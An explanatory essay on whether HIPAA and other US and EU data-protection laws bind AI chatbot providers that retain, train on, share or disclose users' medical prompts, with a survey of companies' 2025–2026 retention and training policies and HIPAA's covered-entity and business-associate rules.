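# Should HIPAA and other data-protection laws cover AI providers that store what users type?

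## The question and the legal terms it turns on

Whatever a person types into a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini goes to the company that runs it. Suppose a patient downloads a blood test report from a hospital, pastes it into a consumer chatbot and asks for an explanation of the results. The report includes the patient's name, birth date and insurance number. The hospital must follow the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), the main US law on the privacy of medical records, but the chatbot company usually does not have to, even though it now holds the same information.

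HIPAA requires the hospital to keep reasonable safeguards around the report, and to notify the patient and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) if a data breach exposes it. The company's duties come mostly from its own terms of service and from laws written with other businesses in mind. In CyberScoop's *Your AI doctor doesn’t have to follow the same privacy rules*, Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology and the security consultant Carter Groome judged that HIPAA almost certainly does not cover OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (Austria, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of health, who agreed in January 2026 that "HIPAA doesn't apply" to the company's consumer products.

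If a hospital hires an AI provider (a company that runs an AI model as a service and receives what users type or upload) to handle patient records, the provider does take on HIPAA duties for that work. Genevieve Kanter, a health-policy scholar, warned in USC Price School's *Why doctors using ChatGPT are unknowingly violating HIPAA* that clinicians who use chatbots to organise notes or draft letters to insurers may be breaking the law. A doctor can therefore breach HIPAA by pasting a patient's report into a chatbot, even though the patient would not breach it by pasting the same report.

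### Who holds the data, or what the data is

A privacy law can be status-based or data-based. A status-based law puts duties on the kinds of organisation it names, so a blood-test report loses that law's protection once it reaches a holder the law does not name. A data-based law puts duties on anyone who handles a particular kind of information, so the report stays protected, at least in principle, whoever holds it.

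Real statutes mix the two approaches. HIPAA protects only identifiable health information, and only when certain kinds of holders have it. Data-based laws often exempt some holders, such as small firms or private individuals.

Privacy laws also differ in how much of the economy they cover. A sector law governs one field, such as health care or banking, and a general law governs nearly all fields. This distinction is separate from the first one. HIPAA is both a sector law and a status-based one, but Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers only health and applies by the data. Austria summarises the Act as generally requiring a company to get consent to collect consumer health data and separate consent to share it.

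The laws that matter for the blood-test report fall on this grid roughly as follows.

- HIPAA is a status-based sector law, which binds health plans, the clearinghouses that process claims and most health care providers ("covered entities"), along with the contractors that handle patient records for them ("business associates").
- US consumer-protection law, chiefly the ban on unfair and deceptive practices that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, is general and fits the other axis badly, since it turns on a company's conduct more than on its status or its data.
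- State privacy laws are mostly data-based, some confined to health, as Washington's is, and others general.
- The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is data-based and general, and it places health data in a specially sensitive class, as Li, in *Patient rights and AI medical chatbots*, explains.

HIPAA's narrow reach reflects its original purpose. Congress passed the act in 1996 to make health insurance easier to get and keep, to fight fraud and waste, and to standardise electronic paperwork, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A fallback clause required HHS to write privacy standards if Congress did not pass a privacy law by a deadline. Congress did not, so HHS wrote the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which binds the parties to health-insurance paperwork. Congress was not considering chatbots in 1996, so their omission is poor evidence, for either side, of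 what it wanted for them.

The United States has no general federal privacy law to cover data that falls outside HIPAA. In January, Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, concluded that ChatGPT is therefore "only bound by its own disclosures and promises", which OpenAI can change at any time (reprinted in EPIC 2026). That is close to right about federal limits on what a company may choose to promise, but it goes too far as a description of all the law. Washington's act applies whatever a company promises, and in 2024 the FTC updated a rule on breach notification to cover health apps outside HIPAA.

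### Four things a company can do with a prompt

An AI provider can do at least four different things with a prompt, and a law may govern one of them but not another. A prompt here means whatever a user types, says or uploads, including files.

The provider can keep the prompt and the answer after the user has the reply, which lawyers and engineers call retention. How long it keeps them varies by product and setting. Retention matters partly because the company can later train on a stored blood-test report or produce it in a lawsuit, which it cannot do once it has deleted the report. The same report can also be stored in two places under different rules. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the July announcement of a feature that links the chatbot to medical records, promises that when a user disconnects a source, OpenAI will delete the data synced from it within 30 days. Data already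 in the user's chat history stays until the user deletes those conversations.

The provider can also train on it, using stored conversations to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The same announcement rules this out for connected medical records and conversations that use them, whatever the user's training setting. For other conversations, that setting applies. The patient who pastes the blood-test report by hand therefore gets a weaker promise than one who links a hospital account, even though the numbers in the report are the same. Austria, writing in December, quotes a current OpenAI privacy notice under which "conversations that reference Connected Health Accounts data" may help improve the company's models, depending on the user's settings. This seems to conflict with the July text and puts even the stronger promise in some doubt.

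Sharing or selling a prompt passes it to someone else. EPIC's *OpenAI Launched ChatGPT Health and Quietly Moved Your Medical Records Outside HIPAA* excerpts an article which says that a hospital cannot sell a patient's diagnosis to an advertiser, while OpenAI, outside HIPAA, faces no such federal constraint. Geoghegan made a similar point to CyberScoop about sales to data brokers. A company's privacy promises do have some legal force. In 2023, the telemedicine company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million in an FTC case after it shared customers' health information with advertising platforms despite telling them it would not. Customer data can also become an asset in a court-supervised sale, as genetic data did when the testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025.

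Some sharing is part of how the product works. Many health chatbots are "wrappers", apps built on another company's model, so a prompt may reach two companies before the user sees a reply. The app's maker cannot always say what the second company does with the text, according to an expert who spoke to Healthcare Brew. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that members of Congress proposed a ban in June 2026 on selling health and location data that people enter into AI systems. The ban would probably not apply when a wrapper sends prompts to the company whose model it uses. By itself, it would also leave a company free to store the blood-test report and train on it.

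Finally, the provider can hand the prompt to a court. The other side in a divorce or an injury claim may subpoena documents, including chat logs. According to the article excerpted by EPIC, a litigant could potentially obtain chatbot data "with far fewer procedural hurdles" than records held by a health care provider. Some of those hurdles come from HIPAA. If a lawyer's subpoena arrives without a judge's order, a hospital generally needs assurance that the party seeking the records has tried to notify the patient or has sought a court order protecting them. A company outside HIPAA doesn't need this assurance. Its own promises not to train on prompts or sell them don't help much either, because it must still obey a valid order for whatever it has kept.

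### Why the question became pressing in 2025 and 2026

People were pasting test results into chatbots before any company built a product for it. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) mentions blood tests and medical scans among the things users had already uploaded. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (KFF, 2026) provides the best measure of how many people do so. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026, and 32% said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. That is 13% of all adults, or roughly 35 million people, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

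In a second poll, from May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. OpenAI's counts are far larger because they cover the world. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that health care made up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages in January, with over 40 million people asking about it every day. The number asking each week rose from 230 million in January to more than 300 million in July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. We can learn little about privacy from these figures alone, since a question about a sore knee need not identify anyone. KFF's 13% figure is much closer to the blood-test case.

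KFF found that 77% of adults were worried about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, as were 65% of those who had shared some. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Healthcare Brew that many users may not realise HIPAA does not cover these chatbots. Some people also use a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor. Among those who had asked about physical health, 42% did not follow up with a doctor or other professional, and 19% of everyone who used AI for health information gave the cost of care as a major reason. If they had described the same symptoms in a clinic, HIPAA would in most cases have protected the notes.

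AI companies then began to ask for medical records directly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* announced the product on January 7, 2026, as a separate space where users could connect medical records and wellness apps. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) observed that the launch formalised what many people were already doing. OpenAI said at the time that it would keep the health information apart from other chats, but more than 70% of early testers' health conversations took place outside the dedicated space. When OpenAI opened the feature to adult users across the United States on July 23, it let them allow ChatGPT to use connected records in any conversation. By then, Microsoft and Amazon had their own health chatbots, Healthcare Dive reported, and Anthropic and Google had also released AI health products.

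A change to HIPAA will soon speed up this traffic. On November 19, 2026, HHS published a final rule that strengthens patients' right to copies of their records. From July 19, 2027, a hospital must answer a request within 15 days instead of 30, with one extension available, and must send an electronic copy through a "personal health application" if it can readily do so, at no charge to the patient (Hellman, 2026, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*). *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule defines such an application as a consumer-directed app that no covered entity or business associate manages. A chatbot with a medical-records connection seems to fit that definition. If it does, HIPAA will require the hospital to send the blood-test report, quickly and free of charge, to a company that HIPAA does not cover.

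Patients have good reason to want their records in usable form, and the rule has supporters for that reason. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) reports that two speakers at an industry conference, Kristen Valdes and Lisa Bari, welcomed the rule and pressed for records that AI can use. The dispute is over what rules should bind the company that receives the records.

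Lawmakers could extend existing laws, either by adding AI providers to the organisations HIPAA binds or by giving consumer health data matching protections, as the Health Information Privacy Reform Act now before the Senate would. Or they could write different rules based on what AI providers do with prompts. The June bill against selling health data takes this second approach, as does Austria's proposal that Congress require consent for each use of a connected record, deletion when the patient withdraws consent, and a list with every answer of the records the chatbot used.

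## What AI providers keep of a prompt

When the patient with the blood-test report presses send, the text goes to the AI provider's servers, where the model processes it and generates a reply. OpenAI encrypts ChatGPT conversations in transit and in storage, which guards against someone who taps the connection or steals a disk. This encryption does not hide the report from OpenAI, because the model has to process the full text, including the patient's name, birth date and insurance number. After the reply, the company needs the report again only to answer follow-up questions. What else it does with the text depends on its terms and on settings the patient may never have opened.

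### The chat and the file

OpenAI keeps a ChatGPT conversation, archived or not, until the user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately and is scheduled for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI can keep it longer for security or legal reasons. A court order, for example, required the company to preserve deleted chats for several months of 2025. The 30-day limit also doesn't apply to chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and detached from the account.

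A medical report uploaded as a file can remain stored after the patient deletes the chat. ChatGPT can save uploads separately, in an area called Library or Space. Deleting the chat also deletes the file only if a checkbox for this appears and the patient leaves it ticked. Otherwise the file stays until the patient deletes it from that area. A patient who pastes the results as text instead has only the chat to delete.

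ChatGPT users can also choose a temporary chat before they start typing, which keeps less data than any other setting open to ordinary users. OpenAI leaves the chat out of the user's history, creates no memories from it and doesn't train on it, but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

In 2025, Google kept chats with its Gemini chatbot for 18 months by default, and users could change this to three or 36 months, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford analysis of privacy policies (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Meta set no fixed limit. It told users that it kept information "as long as we need it to provide our Products", or to meet legal obligations and protect its own or others' interests.

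### Copies that the delete button misses

AI providers run automatic classifiers over prompts to catch abuse, such as requests for help with weapons. In September 2025, *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, reported that if Anthropic's classifiers flagged a prompt, the company could keep the prompt and answer for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. OpenAI could keep flagged prompts indefinitely. A request to explain a cholesterol reading should rarely trigger these classifiers, but Mireshghallah and Li call the criteria opaque, and a patient has no good way to check.

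Google and OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that human reviewers look at some chats. Google asked users not to enter "any data you would not want a reviewer to see", which would rule out most medical records. It kept reviewed chats for three years, even if the user deleted the original. It disconnected these copies from the user's account, but that does little to hide a patient's identity when the chat includes a blood-test report with their name on it. King and colleagues recount that contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifiable information, and that the reporters identified at least one person from the chat data.

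Rating an answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button creates another copy of the conversation. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, a user who rated an answer allowed the company to train on the entire conversation, even if that user had opted out of training. Anthropic kept rated conversations for up to ten years and Google for up to three. A patient who clicks thumbs-up because the AI explained a medical report clearly therefore hands over the report too. The companies disclose this in their help pages, but few patients would guess it from the icon, and Mireshghallah and Li call the practice deceptive.

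### Training by default

OpenAI trains on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the opt-out applies to new conversations, so a patient who pastes in a medical report on Monday and opts out on Tuesday has no assurance that Monday's chat will be excluded. Deleting the chat later does not undo past training. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data before using it.

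Anthropic used to train on consumer conversations only if users had explicitly agreed. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on them by default, and it gave existing users until September 28 to opt out. For those who did not opt out, the retention period rose from 30 days to five years. The change covered the free, Pro and Max versions of its chatbot, Claude, but not its commercial customers.

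After Anthropic's switch, all six large US developers appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. King and colleagues reached this result by hand-coding 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly in their May 2025 versions. The main privacy policies left out much of what they needed, and they had to read six separate documents to work out OpenAI's practices.

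Only Microsoft described removing particular identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, from users' chats before training on them. It also excluded the contents of uploaded files, such as a PDF of blood results, whereas Amazon, Google and OpenAI said they might train on uploads. Even careful removal of identifiers leaves sensitive details in chats, because people explain their circumstances when they ask for help. King and colleagues give the example of a user who reveals an HIV infection and that it came from intravenous drug use.

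These findings are based on what companies wrote, not on what they were observed doing. King and colleagues generally counted a policy saying that a company "may" train on chats as a yes, though such wording does not prove that the company trains on any given chat. Amazon's written policies did not mention training on chats, so for Amazon they relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface. The study establishes that the companies had reserved the right to train on the blood-test report, but how often they exercise that right is unknown.

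Organisations that pay for business accounts get better terms. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company does not by default train on data from its enterprise products, ChatGPT for Healthcare or its API, the interface through which other companies build on its models. King and colleagues found that developers typically exclude enterprise data from training, and they call the result a two-tiered system. OpenAI may train on the blood-test report if the patient puts it into a personal account, but by default won't if a hospital employee puts it into the hospital's own ChatGPT account.

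The OpenAI terms below are those in force in 2026. The other companies' terms date from 2025, as reported by King and colleagues and by Mireshghallah and Li.

| Type | Product | Training on prompts | Retention and deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Consumer | Claude (Anthropic) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Five years, or 30 days for users who opt out; longer for flagged or rated chats |
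| Consumer | Gemini (Google) | Yes, unless the user changes an account setting | 18 months by default; deletion takes up to two months, and backups last up to six |
| Consumer | Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes, unless the user opts out; uploaded files excluded | Limited period |
| Consumer | Meta AI (Meta) | Yes, with no clear way to opt out | No fixed limit |
| Business | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No, by default | The organisation's policy applies |
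| Business | Claude under commercial terms | No, by default | Some customers have contracts for zero retention |
| Health, for patients | Health in ChatGPT | Connected records, no; chats that refer to them, yes, unless the user opts out | Connected records go within 30 days of disconnection; chats stay until the user deletes them |
| Health, for hospitals | ChatGPT for Healthcare | No, by default | The organisation's policy applies |

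### Memory and advertising

A chatbot with a memory feature carries details from one conversation into later ones. If ChatGPT stores a note that the patient has high blood sugar, the note can shape an answer about recipes a month later. That can be useful, but it also spreads the report's contents beyond the chat where the patient entered them. In 2025, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all offered some form of lasting personalisation, and OpenAI switched it on by default. King and colleagues noted that ChatGPT could also draw on memories when it sent queries to outside search companies. Information from the blood test could therefore reach a company the patient had never dealt with.

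OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and revised its US privacy policy on April 30. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026), the new version was the first to state explicitly that OpenAI receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with marketing partners to target ads elsewhere. The article also reported that the company's internal target for advertising revenue in 2026 was $2.4 billion. OpenAI has promised not to target ads using medical records that people connect to ChatGPT, but a medical report that a patient pastes into an ordinary chat falls under the general privacy policy.

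### The separate health space, and its end

The first version of ChatGPT Health put a wall around health chats, files and memories, and OpenAI did not train on any of them, according to an early help page, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology saw a risk in how much depended on that wall. With OpenAI exploring advertising and AI companies competing on personalisation, the separation between health data and ChatGPT's other memories had to be "airtight", Crawford argued in a statement carried by Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?*

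The built-in separation lasted about six months, until OpenAI let ChatGPT use connected health records in any conversation in July. OpenAI reasoned that health questions come up everywhere, and that someone looking for a restaurant, for example, might want the chatbot to remember a food allergy. Early testers' chats and files remain in a separate project that keeps the old controls. Other users who want their health memories kept apart now have to create their own project and turn on project-only memory.

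OpenAI has also dropped its July promise not to train on conversations that use connected records. Its *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on November 19, 2026, excludes from training only the data that ChatGPT receives from a hospital or health app. OpenAI may use conversations that refer to this data, "and content derived from it", to improve its models if the user's settings allow it. The current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, has the same rule. An explanation of a blood test will usually repeat the numbers, so OpenAI can train on those numbers even though the record itself is excluded.

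The advertising promise has narrowed in the same way. In July it covered connected records and the conversations that used them, but the November notice mentions only the records. The notice therefore no longer forbids OpenAI from targeting ads based on those conversations, though this is not evidence that it does so.

In July, ChatGPT asked by default before it used connected records. The default is now "Allow low-risk actions", the third of four settings, after "Always ask" and "Allow read actions". The settings appear to run from strict to loose. If so, ChatGPT can now read the blood-test report for an answer without asking first. It also has more occasions to do so, because in November OpenAI extended the feature to Android, its desktop app and its personal AI agents, as Austria reports, and added reminders and updates that the patient receives without asking a question.

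OpenAI still adds extra encryption for connected data, keeps its 30-day deletion rule, and says it does not sell users' personal data. But it can disclose data to its contractors, to comply with legal obligations, or as part of a business transaction. It can also revise the notice "from time to time", and says only that it "may" tell users about material changes by email or some other notification. The limits on training and advertising and the rule on when ChatGPT asks permission are therefore company policy.

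Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AI companies besides OpenAI that promise isolated storage and separate memories for health data, and suggests that this may become an industry standard. Regulators can hold a company to such a promise while it is in effect, as the FTC did with GoodRx. But OpenAI's experience with its health space gives little reason to expect a voluntary standard to last once users find it inconvenient.

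The Forum also raises the problem that medical records contain information about other people, such as relatives with inherited conditions and the clinicians who wrote the notes. OpenAI invites users to add their family history when they connect their records. Better settings for the patient would not solve this problem, because a patient can agree to the upload without the agreement of a mother whose diabetes appears in the file.

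### What the apps disclose, and what users do

Smaller health apps often tell users less than the large companies do. For *Can I Trust This Chatbot?*, Yener, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 12 health chatbots available in the United States, selected from 120 app-store search results. They signed up for each one, used it for at least 20 minutes and checked its privacy policy. Six of the apps showed no privacy policy at sign-up, and only two let a new user refuse data sharing at that point. About five said how long they would store data, and none explained what would happen after a data breach.

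Only one of the twelve apps mentioned complying with HIPAA, but this matters less than it might seem to, because HIPAA does not cover most of them and a claim of compliance could falsely reassure users. The lack of stated storage periods matters more, because some of the apps invited people to upload laboratory results. The sample is too small to support precise percentages for the whole market, and the method could not show what the apps actually did with the data.

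Better notices might not change much for people who have few alternatives. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 US adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks, such as schoolwork or planning, and drifted into personal matters without quite noticing. They told the chatbots about mental-health diagnoses, traumas, relationship conflicts and money troubles, often during conversations meant to be about something else.

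Many of the volunteers knew about the risks. Those who understood the companies' data practices well were not reliably more worried or more careful, and some had stopped seeing a therapist because of the cost. One reasoned that if companies were going to use the data anyway, "let me use it for my advantage". Several had chosen Claude over ChatGPT for its privacy terms at the time, though people can choose only among the terms companies offer. Because this was a small group who already relied on chatbots, KFF's survey of US adults is a better guide to how common any of this is.

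It is hard to write a privacy rule around "health chatbots" because conversations drift from one topic to another, as Vecchione and colleagues describe. A person who asks for help with a work email may mention a diagnosis three messages later. Protections that apply only inside a health product, or only to connected records, would not cover that disclosure.

### How strangers came to read stored chats

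Several known exposures came from features for sharing chats. ChatGPT let users create a link to a conversation, and in 2025 some of those conversations appeared in web searches because OpenAI had made them available to search engines. OpenAI withdrew the feature after a public backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon also posted shared chats from its Nova chatbot for search engines to index, with the user's name removed. Removing the user's name would not have hidden the identity of a patient who shared a conversation containing the blood-test report, because the report includes the patient's name.

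In the largest case of this kind that Mireshghallah and Li list, public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot, Grok. A patient might share a chat so that a sister can read an explanation of test results, without realising that strangers may also be able to open the link. Rules that only require companies to secure their servers against intruders would do little to prevent this, since the product itself published the text.

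Stolen passwords can also expose saved prompts. Mireshghallah and Li report that more than 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details appeared on dark-web markets. Anyone who logs in with one can read the saved history, so the damage depends on how much the account still holds. A participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues remarked that anyone who wanted to know the participant's "deepest fears and insecurities" could log in and read the questions. Safeguards like two-step verification make such theft harder, but only one of the 12 health apps that Yener and colleagues tested offered one.

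## How HIPAA decides whom it covers

HIPAA would protect the patient more firmly than a company policy, but only if it binds the company that holds the blood-test report. Under the definitions in an HHS regulation, 45 CFR 160.103, HIPAA binds the company if it is a covered entity or if it handles protected health information (PHI), meaning identifiable health information, on behalf of one. Otherwise, HIPAA does not apply to the company, however sensitive the report is.

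### The two questions

Health plans, clearinghouses and most health care providers are covered entities under HIPAA. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) includes a provider only if it sends health information electronically as part of certain transactions. Most are insurance paperwork, such as claims and eligibility checks. This condition excludes some people who provide health care, such as a therapist who takes only cash and never files an electronic claim.

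OpenAI is unlikely to be a covered entity when its chatbot explains a cholesterol reading, even if the explanation counts as health care, because OpenAI does not bill the patient's insurer for it. An AI service that treated patients and sent electronic claims to their insurers would itself be a covered entity.

In its commentary on the original rule, reprinted in the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, HHS acknowledged that many other organisations use identifiable health information, but said Congress had given it authority over only these three kinds. HHS concluded that information loses the rule's protection once it leaves covered entities, their business associates and a few related bodies.

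The second question concerns contractors. Under the definition reprinted by Bricker Graydon, a business associate is someone outside a covered entity's workforce who "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" PHI on its behalf. The work must be something HIPAA regulates, such as billing, data analysis or quality assurance. Since 2013 the definition has also included subcontractors. If a hospital hires an app company that sends patient records to another company's model, both companies are business associates.

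The words "on behalf of" are the most important in this definition. If an AI provider runs the same model on the same servers for a hospital and for a patient, HIPAA binds it only in its work for the hospital.

HIPAA can apply to only part of an organisation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a university that runs a hospital can declare itself a "hybrid entity", and most of the privacy and security rules then apply only to its health care component. If the university library gave students a chatbot, HIPAA would normally not cover a blood-test report typed into it, even if the university's hospital had done the test.

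### Why storage counts

A company that stores patient records for a hospital is a business associate even if its staff never open them, as HHS explained when it revised the definition in 2013. The department's 2016 guidance applied this reasoning to cloud companies, including those that store only encrypted PHI and have no decryption key.

HHS wanted the company that controls the servers to have duties of its own, even if it lacks the key and cannot read the records, because HIPAA's Security Rule requires records to stay accurate and available as well as confidential. Encryption does not stop malicious software from corrupting a file, and it does not help a doctor who needs blood results during a power failure.

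HHS makes an exception for companies that only carry information, such as the postal service or an internet provider, which it calls conduits. A conduit can store information briefly if the transmission requires it. HHS reads the exception narrowly and excludes storage companies because their opportunity to see the information is persistent rather than transient.

An AI provider working for a hospital could not plausibly claim to be a conduit, because its model processes the text of the report and produces new text about the patient, which goes well beyond delivery. Zero retention lowers the risk of a later leak, but HIPAA would still apply, because even a provider that deletes every prompt immediately has received PHI and created more of it.

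The cloud guidance therefore gives only limited support to the view that HIPAA must already cover ChatGPT because OpenAI stores so many medical details. Storing such details makes a company a business associate when it does so for a hospital, but not when it does so for the patient, however long it keeps them.

### Five routes for one report

The blood-test report can reach an AI provider in at least five ways, with different results under HIPAA.

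| Route | Whom HIPAA binds | What would break HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| The patient types it into a free chatbot | The hospital, for its own copy only | Nothing the patient or the AI provider does |
| The hospital's portal sends it to a chatbot app at the patient's request | The hospital, until the report arrives | An improper refusal or delay by the hospital |
| A nurse enters it into a chatbot the hospital licenses | The hospital and the AI provider | Use without the required contract, or for a purpose HIPAA forbids |
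| A nurse pastes it into a personal account | The hospital; the AI provider's position is unclear | The nurse's disclosure, for which the hospital answers |
| The patient types it into a chatbot on the hospital's website | The hospital and any AI provider it uses | Running the chatbot without the required contract |

HIPAA does not cover a medical report that a patient types into a free chatbot. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, told Harvard Law Today that this is because the patient is the one moving the information from a protected setting to a company outside it. He added that companies have sometimes claimed that new terms apply retroactively, as 23andMe did with genetic data.

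The chatbot's copy of the report has the same status under HIPAA if the hospital sends it through the portal. HIPAA gives patients a right to their records, and the hospital is complying with that right. HHS explained in 2019 that a hospital is not responsible for what happens to the data afterwards if the patient chose the app and the hospital did not supply it. The hospital also cannot refuse to send the report because it distrusts the app's privacy practices.

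Convenience also leads patients to share more than a doctor would. Cohen observed that a doctor who refers someone with a new breast mass to a surgeon sends the relevant scans and history but leaves out "a decade-old psychiatric record". A patient who connects a whole portal account shares the records without picking out the relevant ones. HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule limits many disclosures to what the purpose requires, but it doesn't apply when patients get their own records.

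A nurse can lawfully enter the report into a chatbot that the hospital licenses if the hospital has a business associate agreement with the AI provider and the nurse has a permitted purpose, such as preparing a summary for the doctor. The minimum necessary rule has an exception for disclosures to health care providers for treatment, but an AI company is not a health care provider. On a plain reading, the nurse should therefore leave out the patient's insurance number if the summary does not need it.

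If the nurse pastes the same report into a personal account, the hospital has disclosed PHI to a company with which it has no agreement. Genevieve Kanter warned clinicians about this practice. The hospital is responsible for what its staff do and must have a policy for disciplining them. Unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised, it must treat the disclosure as a breach and notify the patient within 60 days of discovering it. It may never discover the breach, however, because it cannot see the nurse's personal account.

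It is less clear whether the AI provider also breaks the law. HHS holds that a company becomes a business associate by what it does, so the lack of a contract is not in itself a defence. But it is debatable whether a company that serves a nurse's private account is acting on behalf of the hospital, and the company usually won't know that the user is a nurse. Under the 2016 cloud guidance, which covers a similar case, a cloud company that learns it is holding a hospital's PHI must start complying, return the data, or destroy it if the customer agrees. The company has a defence if it was not wilfully neglectful and fixes the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known about it.

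Hospitals had this problem with cloud storage before chatbots. In 2016, Oregon Health & Science University paid HHS $2.7 million for several failings, including storing information about more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without a business associate agreement.

The chatbot on the hospital's website shows most clearly how little the text itself affects whether HIPAA applies. The patient enters the same report they gave the free chatbot, and perhaps gets an answer from the same model. But because the hospital offers the service, the report becomes PHI when it arrives, and any outside AI provider that processes it is the hospital's business associate. The regulation's definition of a business associate specifically includes companies that offer people a personal health record on a covered entity's behalf.

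In June 2024 a federal court in Texas threw out part of HHS's guidance on web tracking, which had treated a visitor's IP address, combined with a visit to a public page about a health condition, as protected health information (PHI) in some circumstances. The ruling somewhat narrowed what counts as PHI on hospitals' public web pages, but it would be of little use to a hospital whose patient had typed in a blood-test report with a name and birth date on it.

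These results follow from the definitions, but they are hard to defend as a guide to risk. A company that offers a free chatbot and keeps the report for years has no HIPAA duties, while a hospital's contractor that deletes it within the hour has a full set. Defenders of HIPAA's approach usually argue that patients may do as they like with their own records, and that the law should control institutions that hold records patients could not avoid creating. This explains why the patient breaks no law by sharing the report, but not why the company that receives it should have so few duties to the patient.

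### What the contract requires

A business associate agreement commits the AI provider to use PHI only as the agreement allows or other law requires. The provider must also protect the data under the Security Rule, which involves assessing risks and controlling who has access. It must report breaches to the hospital without unreasonable delay, within 60 days at most, and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. It must help the hospital meet patients' requests to see or correct their records, and give HHS access to its relevant books. Since 2013 HHS has been able to penalise business associates directly for many failures.

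When the contract ends, the provider must return or destroy the PHI if feasible, and keep protecting any it cannot return or destroy. A provider can delete a stored blood-test report, but if it has already trained a model on the report, it cannot easily remove the report's influence from the model's weights.

The regulations have no specific rule on training a model, so whether HIPAA allows it depends on the purpose. In general, a hospital cannot authorise its contractor to use PHI in ways that HIPAA would forbid the hospital itself. Adjusting a model on the hospital's own records to improve the summaries it writes for that hospital could well count as part of running the hospital. Training a general model to sell to others is much harder to justify without patients' permission.

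AI providers have two possible arguments for wider training, though neither is strong. An agreement can let a business associate use PHI for its own "proper management and administration". Lawyers disagree about how much this phrase covers, but improving a product for other customers seems very different from keeping the company's accounts. An agreement can also permit data aggregation. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines this as combining PHI from more than one covered entity for analysis related to those entities' health care operations. That includes comparing infection rates at ten hospitals, but mostly excludes building a commercial chatbot from their records.

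A provider can train on records more easily if the agreement lets it de-identify them first. Properly de-identified data is no longer PHI, so HIPAA doesn't limit training on it. A hospital that wants to prevent this has to keep that permission out of the contract. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products, which is useful to hospitals, but the wording of each agreement matters more.

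AI providers offer these agreements for only some products. In early 2026 OpenAI offered them for its API, ChatGPT for Healthcare and organisations with managed Enterprise or Edu accounts. Anthropic offered them for its API and for a version of its enterprise plan. Microsoft and Google covered certain AI services in their cloud and office software under their standard agreements. An agreement may exclude features such as web search, so a hospital cannot assume it covers the whole product.

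The companies did not offer business associate agreements for their free chatbots or individual subscriptions. A patient could not get HIPAA protection by asking for one, because a contract with a patient doesn't make a company a covered entity's business associate. Such a contract could create duties under contract law, but HHS would not enforce them.

### What HIPAA allows even when it applies

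HIPAA lets a hospital use and share PHI for treatment, payment and health care operations without asking the patient's permission. The hospital can send the blood-test report to a specialist or to the patient's insurer. Operations is the loosest of the three categories and includes quality reviews, staff training, audits and business planning. HIPAA also permits some disclosures for public health, research, law enforcement and court cases, under conditions that vary.

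An AI company can receive many identifiable records this way. In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* revealed that Ascension, a large US hospital chain, was sending millions of patients' records to Google, including names and birth dates, without telling the patients or their doctors. Both companies said the project was lawful under a business associate agreement. HHS opened an inquiry, but HIPAA does not require a hospital to get patients' consent before hiring a technology company to process their records.

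HIPAA is stricter about selling PHI or using it for marketing, for which a hospital generally needs the patient's written authorisation. One exception lets a hospital transfer records to another covered entity that buys it. Hospitals can also sell de-identified data without the patient's consent or knowledge. Truveta, founded by US health systems, sells researchers and drug companies access to such data.

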